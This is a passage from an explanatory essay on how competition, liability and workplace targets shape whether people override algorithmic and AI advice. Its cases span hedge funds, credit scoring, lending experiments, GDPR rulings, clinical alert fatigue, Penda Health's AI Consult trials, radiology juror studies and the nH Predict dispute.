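Those clients don't always want a fund that follows a model. Harvey and colleagues report that some of the largest investors in hedge funds partly or wholly avoided systematic funds because they considered them hard to understand or too dependent on past data. At the end of 2014, systematic funds made up 31% of hedge funds but managed only 26% of the money. But in 2016, according to Bloomberg, clients put $21 billion into quantitative hedge funds and took $60 billion out of the rest.

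Individual funds also differ from one another far more than systematic funds differ from discretionary ones on average. In each of the four groups in the table, a fund at the 75th percentile earned between 5.5 and 7.7 percentage points a year more than one at the 25th. A good discretionary manager can therefore beat most systematic funds even in years when systematic funds have the higher average return. The comparison also depends on market conditions. According to Oninvest, many funds run by people did noticeably better than most algorithmic ones in the first half of 2025, when American policy was hard to predict.

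### Language models in the fund

Language models have brought machine advice to discretionary managers who never built trading systems. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared how the returns of adopters and non-adopters changed after ChatGPT launched in 2022. Hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2–4% a year higher than those that didn't. Other kinds of fund gained nothing. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found no significant gain for smaller, younger and less active hedge funds.

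Almost any fund can subscribe to ChatGPT, so access alone can't explain the difference. Sheng and colleagues attribute the gains to the funds' AI specialists and to ChatGPT's ability to analyse information about particular companies. This creates competitive pressure to use the tool well, but the estimate concerns adoption and doesn't show whether the successful managers accepted most of the model's conclusions or used it to find facts for their own conclusions.

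Funds disclose little about how they divide work between models and managers. Chuang and Kuan note that managers avoid precise descriptions of their strategies because they want room to change them. One plausible division is that the language model reads filings and news while a manager decides what to buy. The manager can then veto any trade, but may know only what the model's summary says about the company.

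Some systematic firms are moving further in Simons's direction. AQR Capital Management, a large quantitative manager, expanded its use of algorithms across different kinds of assets in 2025. Its co-founder Cliff Asness admits that it is hard to explain to clients why a model trades as it does, especially when the model is losing money. People who can't explain a trade can still reduce the model's risk or switch it off, but they have little basis for identifying which trade is wrong.

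## Credit scores and lenders' discretion

Loan officers may know things that a credit score leaves out, so they have a better chance of improving on the advice than correspondence chess players do. In experiments, they have sometimes done so. Competition has also pushed officers to override scores, which is unexpected under the argument that rivalry pushes people to follow AI advice.

### What a score predicts

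A credit score estimates how likely someone is to fall behind on a loan, based on how similar borrowers behaved in the past. In *The Incentive Effect of IT*, Paravisini and Schoar (2013) studied the introduction of credit scores at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. A consultant built the scoring model from the bank's records. Using data on loans made in 2009, the model predicted well which loans made in October 2010 would be more than 60 days overdue six or twelve months later. It used facts such as a borrower's age and past late payments, but also loan officers' impressions of how well organised a business was. Soft information like this can therefore enter a score if an officer records it, but recording it doesn't give the officer a veto.

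The lender turns the prediction into a recommendation by choosing a cut-off. Suppose a loan earns 100 in interest if the borrower repays and loses 500 if the borrower defaults. If the chance of default is *p*, the lender can expect

100(1 − *p*) − 500*p*,

which is zero when *p* is one in six, or about 17%. A lender that wants as much profit as possible will approve applicants below that risk and refuse those above it.

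An officer can depart from the cut-off by approving someone whose predicted risk is above it or refusing someone whose predicted risk is below it. This can improve on the score's recommendations even when the score is right about a group as a whole. If 100 applicants each have a predicted risk of 20%, approving them all would lose 2,000 on average. But if officers learn from interviews that half of them have a risk of 10% and the other half 30%, approving only the safer half would earn 2,000 on average.

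A bank can detect a loan officer's wrong approvals more easily than wrong refusals. If an officer approves someone against the score and the loan goes bad, the default appears in the bank's accounts, but an applicant who is wrongly refused goes elsewhere, and the bank never finds out that they would have repaid.

### When the buyer of the loan sets the limit

In the American mortgage market, much of the pressure to follow a score comes from the companies that buy loans. Many lenders sell their mortgages soon after making them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, buy a large share, and other buyers pool mortgages into securities for investors (securitisation). These buyers can't interview every borrower, so they rely on information they can check, such as credit scores. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also supply automated underwriting software that assesses whether a loan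 meets their standards.

A lender can legally approve someone who fails these tests, but it may then have to keep the loan and bear the risk rather than sell it. A lender that needs the money from selling this month's loans to make next month's can't do this often.

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), the economist Benjamin Keys and colleagues compared loans to borrowers with FICO credit scores just above and just below 620. Higher scores mean safer borrowers, and lenders could securitise loans more easily above 620. Among loans with little proof of the borrower's income, the number jumped just above 620, yet those loans defaulted more often than the ones just below it. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan and pass on any losses.

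Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman disputed this in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014). They traced the 620 threshold to guidance from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the 1990s, which advised lenders to look more closely at applicants with lower scores. They also found jumps in lending and defaults at 620 among loans whose chance of securitisation did not jump there. In their view, lenders used 620 as a rule of thumb for when to check carefully, so the extra defaults did not prove that securitisation had made lenders careless.

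The dispute matters a great deal for judging how much securitisation was to blame for bad loans before the 2008 financial crisis. It matters less for judging the value of a veto, because on both accounts lenders examined some applicants more closely than others on the basis of a credit score that outsiders had made important.

Fannie Mae announced in November 2025 that its software would stop applying a fixed minimum credit score of 620 and would instead weigh the score with other facts about the borrower. This may help some applicants with low scores, but it gives lenders little additional discretion, because the software's overall assessment has replaced the fixed minimum.

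### Giving lenders a slider

A firm's own rules can also make a score hard to override. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes an experiment that made it easier for lenders to depart from a score. The lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later. A credit information company, Credit2B, gave them a score for each customer and a recommended credit line, which is the most the customer should owe. Many suppliers required Credit2B's report before they would approve credit. Some let staff depart from the recommendation a little or with a senior manager's consent, and others allowed no departure.

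The experiment covered 428 suppliers with nearly 500,000 customers. The researchers randomly chose half of the suppliers and added a slider to their screens. It started at the recommended credit line, and staff could drag it up or down to reflect what they knew about the customer. Moving it also changed the report, so the report still matched their decision. The slider gave staff no new information about their customers, but it made departing from the recommendation easier.

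Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommendations by 18% more than the others did. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and they didn't lend more in total.

Over the next two months, the share of credit that became overdue fell by 13% more at suppliers with the slider than at those without it. The improvement came mainly from customers that were private companies with no Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account, which made them very hard to research. For listed customers and private ones that used social media, suppliers with the slider did no better than the others. Staff knowledge was therefore valuable where public information was scarcest, though its value may shrink as models draw on more sources.

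The results differed for customers with many suppliers. Suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommendations for these customers, who then paid less reliably than similar customers of suppliers without it. But orders also rose by 68% more at suppliers with the slider. Costello and colleagues suggest that staff accepted more risk to win sales. The model predicted only late payment, so its recommendations could not reflect that trade-off.

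The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Costello and colleagues had only each supplier's total orders, so they could not check whether the extra orders came from the customers that suppliers were competing for. The experiment was also short, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Still, because the suppliers were chosen at random, the experiment is good evidence that easier overrides can improve lending, at least for some borrowers.

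### Committees that expected a score

At BancaMia, the score led junior staff to make more decisions themselves. A committee discussed each application. It included the loan officer who had visited the business, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. They could approve the loan, refuse it, refer it to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information. Head office set the interest rates, and committees refused almost nobody, so they mainly decided how much to lend.

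Paravisini and Schoar ran their experiment in eight branches. At the start of each discussion, they randomly determined whether the committee would see the applicant's score. Committees without the score reached a decision on 89% of applications. Seeing it raised that figure by 4.6 percentage points and roughly halved the number of cases they referred to a regional manager. Committees with the score also spent about 45 seconds more on each application than the average of under five minutes without it, and most of the extra time went to difficult cases. Average loan size and default rates did not change measurably.

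Some committees had to make a provisional decision first, knowing that the score would appear straight afterwards. They too reached more decisions, and three quarters of that increase came before they saw the score, when its content couldn't have helped them. Paravisini and Schoar infer that members worked harder because the whole committee would soon learn from the score what only the loan officer had known. After seeing the score, committees never reversed a provisional refusal, and they referred only one case that they had provisionally decided.

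The order of these steps protected the committee's separate judgement, much as a reviewer protects hers by writing down her own answer before looking at the system's. It also shifted real authority from regional managers to the branches. A bank under competitive pressure has a reason to want that shift, because a regional manager's basic pay is four to eight times a loan officer's.

### Car loans and the pressure to win

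The first premise of the argument about rivalry is that the advice beats unaided human judgement. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) tested this at an American car lender that randomly assigned applications to an automated system or to human underwriters, the staff who approve loans and set their terms. The system's loans earned 10.2% more profit, and their default rate was 6.8% lower. Slides by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) on the same experiment describe about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to some 140,000 loans.

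The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the system's lead was larger on complex ones, where people might have hoped human judgement would help most. The first premise looks true in this business.

Some of the gap arose because the underwriters were trying to win loans. Lenders bid against one another for car loans, and a low interest rate helps to win the bid. This lender required an exception and a higher rate when a high-risk borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters favoured risky borrowers just below that line, where they could still offer a competitive rate. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the line was 8 percentage points lower for the automated system than for the underwriters. Jansen and colleagues compare the underwriters' preference for loans just below the line with the surge in mortgages to borrowers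 with credit scores just above 620.

The underwriters' discretion was expensive partly because they used it to beat other lenders. A firm could respond by automating the decision or by no longer rewarding staff for winning bids. The experiment compared underwriters with an automated system, so it can't show whether underwriters who were free to accept or reject the system's recommendations would have improved on them.

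### Disagreeing at the right time

In a field experiment, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025, *The Power of Disagreement*) gave loan evaluators an algorithm's recommendations under four conditions. The evaluators had either a little or a lot of information about the applicant, and they either could or could not see the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, so in this case the fourth premise, that people can't gain by choosing which advice to refuse, was false.

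Lu explained the result in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already very accurate, and following it was usually sensible. The improvement came from a few cases where evaluators corrected its mistakes. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse. Seeing the algorithm's reasons did not make people disagree much more often, but it helped them choose when to disagree. They did best when they noticed that the reasons were inconsistent. For example, a system might recommend approval while listing mainly signs of financial trouble.

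These corrections mostly helped creditworthy applicants whom the algorithm would have refused, and they did not significantly increase the number of bad loans. A lender that always followed the algorithm would have missed those customers.

W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) gives figures from a related experiment that Lu and Zhang ran with a Chinese microlending platform. Evaluators with the larger data set had about 70 facts on each applicant. Twelve were standard items such as income, and the rest included online shopping, phone use and visits to shopping centres.

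| Who decided, with the larger set of data | Default rate |
|---|---|
| People alone | 10.6% |
| AI alone | 5.2% |
| People who saw the AI's advice and reasons | 3.1% |

People who saw the reasons also reduced a bias in the AI's decisions. The AI had treated online gaming as a sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men because they play more.

A lender that refuses nearly everyone will have few defaults, so default rates can make an overcautious lender look good. The number of good applicants whom evaluators rescued from rejection in *The Power of Disagreement* is therefore better evidence that people added something. These rescues also suggest that loan officers have a less useful veto when their lender buys a score without the reasons behind it.

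### A lender that brought its officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, where loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020. From 2021 an AI system handled every application without them. In mid-2023 the company gave the final decision back to people, this time experienced officers it had hired from other lenders.

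The company restored the human veto it had abolished for two main reasons. First, regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge the riskiest borrowers enough to cover likely losses. In the invented example above, a loan with a 20% risk of default must earn 125 in interest to break even, so a system designed to make a profit has to refuse it if the law caps interest at 100. Second, stiffer competition led the company to seek a wider range of customers, including businesses that it could not judge well from data alone.

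The officers have fairly good working conditions for exercising a real veto over the AI system's recommendations. The system draws on more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the colleague who prepared the application. The officer can change any of the terms and has to write down the reasons.

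Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. The share of all the AI's recommendations that officers overrode is unknown, because Chinese privacy law stops the company from keeping data on rejected applications. Suppose officers approved 1,000 loans, 610 of them against the AI's advice. They overrode about 20% of all its recommendations if they also agreed with it in refusing 2,000 other applicants, but about 55% if they agreed on only 100 refusals.

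Officers also offered borrowers more generous terms than the AI recommended:

| Average terms | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Length | 17 months | 25 months |

Competition may explain part of the difference in interest rates, because officers can take rival lenders' offers into account.

On average, the officers' loans earned 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms. Measured loan by loan, the officers' average advantage was only about 0.2% of the amount lent, and they made about 43% of the loans less profitable. This is weak evidence that they beat the AI, because nobody can observe what would have happened on its terms. Chen and colleagues assumed borrowers would have defaulted just as often and would have borrowed in proportion to their credit limit.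 Where the AI recommended refusing a loan, they assumed the company would have lent the money to someone else at its average rate. If the money would have sat idle, the officers' profitable overrides were worth much more.

The interest rates the AI recommended averaged 18.2%, compared with 16.4% for those used in this estimate. Using the AI's rates throughout would raise its estimated profit and could erase the officers' small advantage, so the safest conclusion is that officers neither gained nor lost much overall. The company loses less than most banks when a borrower defaults. It usually recovers at least the principal, partly because its debt collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates.

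The differences between loans are more informative than the average. Officers contributed about 0.5 percentage points more when their notes mentioned that the borrower's family would help with repayment. They contributed 1 point less when they came from the same province as the borrower, which suggests favouritism. They contributed about 0.7 points less when they had fallen behind their colleagues in loans approved, which the company displays on a large screen.

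The loss was largest, about 1.5 points, for borrowers who already had loans elsewhere. These cases are complicated, and the AI is better placed to analyse the data, but some officers didn't trust it. One told the researchers that officers with over ten years' experience "have better judgement than the model".

In July 2024 the company began giving default rates the same weight as the number of approvals in officers' performance reviews. Some kinds of soft information then added more to profits, and shared origins did less harm, but officers' distrust of the AI became more costly. The same formal veto can therefore produce different results depending on what the company rewards.

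Competition can increase overriding in two ways. If every lender uses the same cut-off, some good customers will be refused by all of them, and a lender whose officers can identify these customers will gain by approving them. Officers may also override a score to avoid losing a customer to a rival, as some suppliers with the slider seem to have done. A high override rate can therefore result from competitive pressure, because officers can feel forced to approve doubtful loans as well as to refuse good ones.

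Competition on price can also make good overrides unprofitable. In the invented example, the safer half of the applicants had a 10% risk of default. If rivals drive the interest on each loan down from 100 to below about 56, the bank would lose money lending to these applicants, so it gains nothing from its officers' ability to recognise them.

### When a score counts as the decision

Noguera (2024) notes in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that a bank employee had made the final decision in the SCHUFA case. Companies had generally believed that involving a person at the end kept them outside Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the rule on decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice instead looked at the score's effect in practice.

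Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The court held that "decision" was broad enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically, which met the second condition. The third depended on whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and the German court had found that banks did.

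The court therefore treated SCHUFA's credit scoring, which took place before the bank employee became involved, as the automated decision. Otherwise the applicant would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, the only company able to give one.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person affected doesn't object. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

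The Verfassungsblog commentary points out that, under the judgment, the same score may be a decision when one bank relies on it alone but only information when another weighs it with other evidence. This is awkward for the agency because it has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how its clients will use the score.

The ruling gives lenders and credit agencies a reason to let officers use their own judgment, because a score that officers regularly weigh against other evidence is less likely to fall under Article 22. It also applies to rival lenders throughout the EU, so a bank that complies need not fall behind the others. But the ruling still allows a bank to follow the score in every case if one of Article 22's exceptions applies, and the person who reviews a complaint may know no more about the score than the officer who refused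 the loan.

A later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), dealt with that lack of information. An Austrian mobile phone company had turned down a customer because of a credit assessment, and the court held that people are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them. If a company says that this would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The explanation is for the applicant, however, so the officer who decides whether to override a score may still have only the number.

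## Clinical advice, liability and staff targets

Doctors override most drug-interaction alerts, a common kind of advice from clinical software. An alert appears when a doctor prescribes a drug that may react badly with another one the patient takes, and the doctor can either change the prescription or override the alert. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled the available studies and put the override rate at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

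These figures are evidence against the argument that competition forces people to follow advice, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The bail algorithm gave judges a recommendation in every case, whereas drug-interaction software shows an alert only when it finds a problem. Suppose a doctor writes 1,000 prescriptions, the software flags 50, and the doctor overrides 40 of those alerts. The override rate is 80%, but the doctor has gone against the software on only 4% of prescriptions.

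### Alert fatigue

Clinicians are right to ignore many alerts. Pharmaceutical Press describes an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts over ten months were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, usually with good reason. A doctor with perfect judgement would have overridden 354, or 93%. Dismissing every alert unread would have raised the override rate only slightly, to 100%, but missed all 28 useful warnings.

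The argument's first premise, that the advice beats unaided human judgement, was plainly false in that department. A high override rate there is better evidence of bad advice than of strong human control, and it may even hide a loss of control. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), by Ray, Wilson and colleagues, describes alert fatigue as people ignoring or overriding alerts, whether or not they matter for the patient, because there are too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* adds that overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that could prevent harm. A doctor with this habit resembles the clerk who refused recommendations by rolling a die, because the content of the alert doesn't affect the response.

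Researchers have had trouble telling whether doctors override alerts out of fatigue or good judgement. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Doctors often gave "Will monitor" as their reason, which explains little. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found a description of how alert fatigue was measured in only one, which simply counted alerts.

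Ray and colleagues also discuss a study in which interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Doctors may have underestimated the danger of interactions, in which case clearer warnings would help more than fewer warnings. If they were only worn out, they would probably have overridden every type of alert about equally often. Ray and colleagues recommend checking whether appropriate responses fall below an established baseline and stay there.

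A hospital can also lower the override rate by making alerts harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that, at one hospital, "mandatory" alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, while warnings stopped 54% and reminders 1%. The three levels covered different kinds of mistake, so the gap isn't due only to how hard the alerts were to dismiss, but it is too large to ignore when comparing override rates between hospitals.

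Hospitals have little competitive reason to stop doctors overriding these alerts. Patients can't see a hospital's override rate, and the benefit of following the alerts is uncertain. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* found only eight qualifying studies from 1990 to the end of 2024 and describes the effect on patients as unproven.

### Penda Health's AI Consult

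The advice was much better at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, see most of its patients. In February 2024 Penda gave them a button that sent visit notes to a language model for comment. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that officers used the button in about 60% of visits but often ignored comments that were correct and easy to act on. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and rated 85 of the comments good or outstanding and none unsafe.

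Penda rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, so that nobody had to ask for its advice. Since January 2025, it has run whenever an officer finishes typing in an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick means the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, found no concerns. A yellow bell marks moderate concerns, which the officer may open or ignore. A red alert appears on screen. The officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

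Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of its officers, and a panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used it. In the main part of the study, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits.

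These gains came only after Penda pressed its officers to act on the advice. In the first month, when Penda mostly let them get used to the tool, treatment errors were only 4% lower with it, too small a difference to rule out chance. Penda also tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the last check of some part of the record still produced a red alert. For officers without the tool, it ran the same checks but hid the results. Both groups started with 35–40% of visits left in red, so officers with the tool were often leaving red alerts unresolved.

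Managers then began weekly coaching and appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions. They told each officer their left-in-red rate and which tenth of officers it put them in. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Penda also made the software faster around this time and officers gained practice, so the coaching doesn't explain the whole drop.

The pressure came from managers who believed the advice was good, and no rival clinic was involved. It applied to good refusals as well as bad ones, because an officer who rightly rejected a red alert still added to the left-in-red rate. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment was left in red, compared with 34% where it was left in green, so the officer may have been right to reject the alert in roughly a third of the red visits. By the end, the 10% of officers with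 the lowest rates left nothing in red. Their rates don't show whether they agreed with every alert or had stopped contesting the ones they thought were wrong.

The reductions in errors may partly reflect better record-keeping, because physicians judged each visit from its written notes. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose officers had the tool said they were no better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, and several OpenAI employees worked on it.

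### A trial with two answers

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a later trial, run between April and July 2025, that focused on patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

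Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The two figures can show opposite effects because the officers with the tool saw a different mix of patients from those without it. In an invented example, the tool cuts failures by a fifth at each of two clinics, but most of the patients treated with it attend Clinic A, where failure is more common.

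| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

Adding the clinics together makes the tool look harmful, but comparing patients within each clinic, which is roughly what the adjustment does, shows the benefit. In the real trial, the clinics were split quite unevenly between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients treated with the tool but only 9% of the others, while Pipeline supplied 2% of the patients treated with the tool and 13% of the others. Agweyu and colleagues don't give the failure rate at each clinic, so this explanation is likely but unproven. Their estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, although each estimate is very uncertain.

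The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but could easily have missed a smaller gain. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A patient choosing between clinics would hardly notice such a difference, and patients in the two groups were equally satisfied. A clinic without the tool would therefore probably not lose many patients to one that had it.

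This time nobody added incentives to use the advice. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their responses justified in only 284 cases. Even if all 284 were full or partial refusals, at least 521 of the officers' 805 departures from the advice (about 65%) were unjustified.

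The officers therefore had real freedom to refuse, but most used it badly, much like the bail judges. That supports the fourth premise, that people can't gain by choosing which advice to refuse. But the third premise failed, because ignoring good advice brought the officers no obvious loss, so competition did not force them to follow the tool.

### The penalty for missing what AI found

A lawsuit can bring such a loss even where hospitals hardly compete. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors. About half read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and the rest about one who had missed a cancer. The researchers randomly varied what they told the jurors about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met their duty of care.

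AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, from a radiology news site, gives the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist:

| What jurors learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
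| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain case, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist rose from 56% to 73% when the radiologist contradicted a correct AI. It fell to 49% when jurors learned that half of the system's alarms were false. The same information made less difference in the cancer case. Bernstein suggested in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people often assume AI "gets everything perfect", and judge a radiologist less harshly once they know the AI makes mistakes.

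In the brain case, the gap between being wrong with the AI and being wrong against it was about 23 percentage points. An extra penalty like this can make someone follow advice they think is probably wrong. However, liability encourages radiologists to accept what the AI finds but not to stop looking when it finds nothing. A radiologist who wrongly accepts an alarm may order another scan, which costs money and worries the patient but is less likely to end in a ruinous lawsuit. Accepting a false all-clear gave radiologists no clear protection unless the jurors knew how rare such errors were.

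In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on the study, said that patients then bear the burden of extra tests. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he said.

### Reading the scan twice

Baird, Bernstein and others reported on a way to reduce the penalty in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (March 2026). They used the brain case again, with 282 people. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist missed the bleed. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Of the jurors, 75% sided against the radiologist who read the scan once and 53% against the one who read it twice.

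The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier study, although the participants were different. Reading first without the AI also strengthens the radiologist's veto by protecting their separate judgement. Legal protection and separate judgement usually conflict, because legal pressure tends to discourage disagreement with the AI, but reading first supports both.

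Reading each scan first without AI takes longer, though, as Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026). Suppose a radiologist spends four minutes reading a scan with AI, and a first reading without it would add three minutes. The radiologist would then read about 69 scans in an eight-hour day instead of 120. A radiology practice paid by the scan could find that hard to afford if its competitors read each scan only once. Competition could therefore remove this safeguard even if radiologists remained free to disagree with the AI.

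### Advice that breaks with custom

AI can also recommend something most doctors would not do, and a doctor who follows that advice may be blamed for departing from normal practice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the test in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Their analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

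Each participant read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The American averages were:

| Dose the patient received | Doctor agreed with the AI | Doctor went against the AI |
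|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Going against the AI lowered the rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving a non-standard dose lowered it by 0.29 points, whether or not the AI had recommended that dose. When the AI recommended standard care, both reductions applied to a doctor who refused. When it recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and refusing each brought one of the reductions, and Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the two choices.

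German physicians also rated a doctor who rejected standard advice as less reasonable than one who accepted it (5.31 versus 6.03). The penalty therefore doesn't depend on lay jurors being overly impressed by technology. But on this evidence it is fairly small and gives doctors no clear legal reason to follow unusual advice.

These experiments have serious limits as a guide to real courts. Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, point out that the participants in Bernstein's study had much less detail than real jurors get. They did not hear rival experts argue about the scan or have to persuade other jurors. In every story the patient had already come to harm, so a doctor can't use the results to estimate how likely a refusal is to end in a lawsuit. The results also don't measure how many doctors change their decisions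 for fear of being sued.

Researchers rely on invented cases partly because most malpractice claims settle out of court and leave no public record, as Penn State notes. Lawyers consider what a jury might decide when they negotiate those settlements, so jurors' attitudes could influence cases that never reach a jury, though the size of that influence is unknown.

### Staying close to the prediction

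Employers can punish disagreement more directly than juries can. The best-known allegation of this concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealth renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The dispute is about Medicare Advantage, under which the government pays private insurers to cover mainly older people.

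In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth's managers had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length predicted by the nH Predict software, and that staff who did not could be disciplined or fired. Patients' families made similar allegations in a lawsuit that month. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is only a guide and does not decide coverage.

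If the allegation is true, these staff had almost no discretion, because one per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff could not have added a day for someone recovering slowly. If it applied to their average, they could have done so only by shortening another patient's stay. Either way, they would have been penalised for a justified extension just as for a mistaken one.

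No court has decided whether the allegation is true. The trial judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them but let the contract claims go ahead. Those claims are about whether UnitedHealth broke its promise to members by using AI to make decisions that its plan documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records that could help settle the matter. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, for the staff who recommend how much care patients should get after a hospital stay. The company must also produce documents from its AI review board, but not the software's source code or data. UnitedHealth objected that one request rested on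 the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, a question the judge left for later.

The order also cites a 2024 report by US Senate staff, which found that UnitedHealth's rate of denying claims for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase alone doesn't show that the software made the decisions, because the rate could have risen either because staff started deferring to low predictions or because managers adopted stricter rules.

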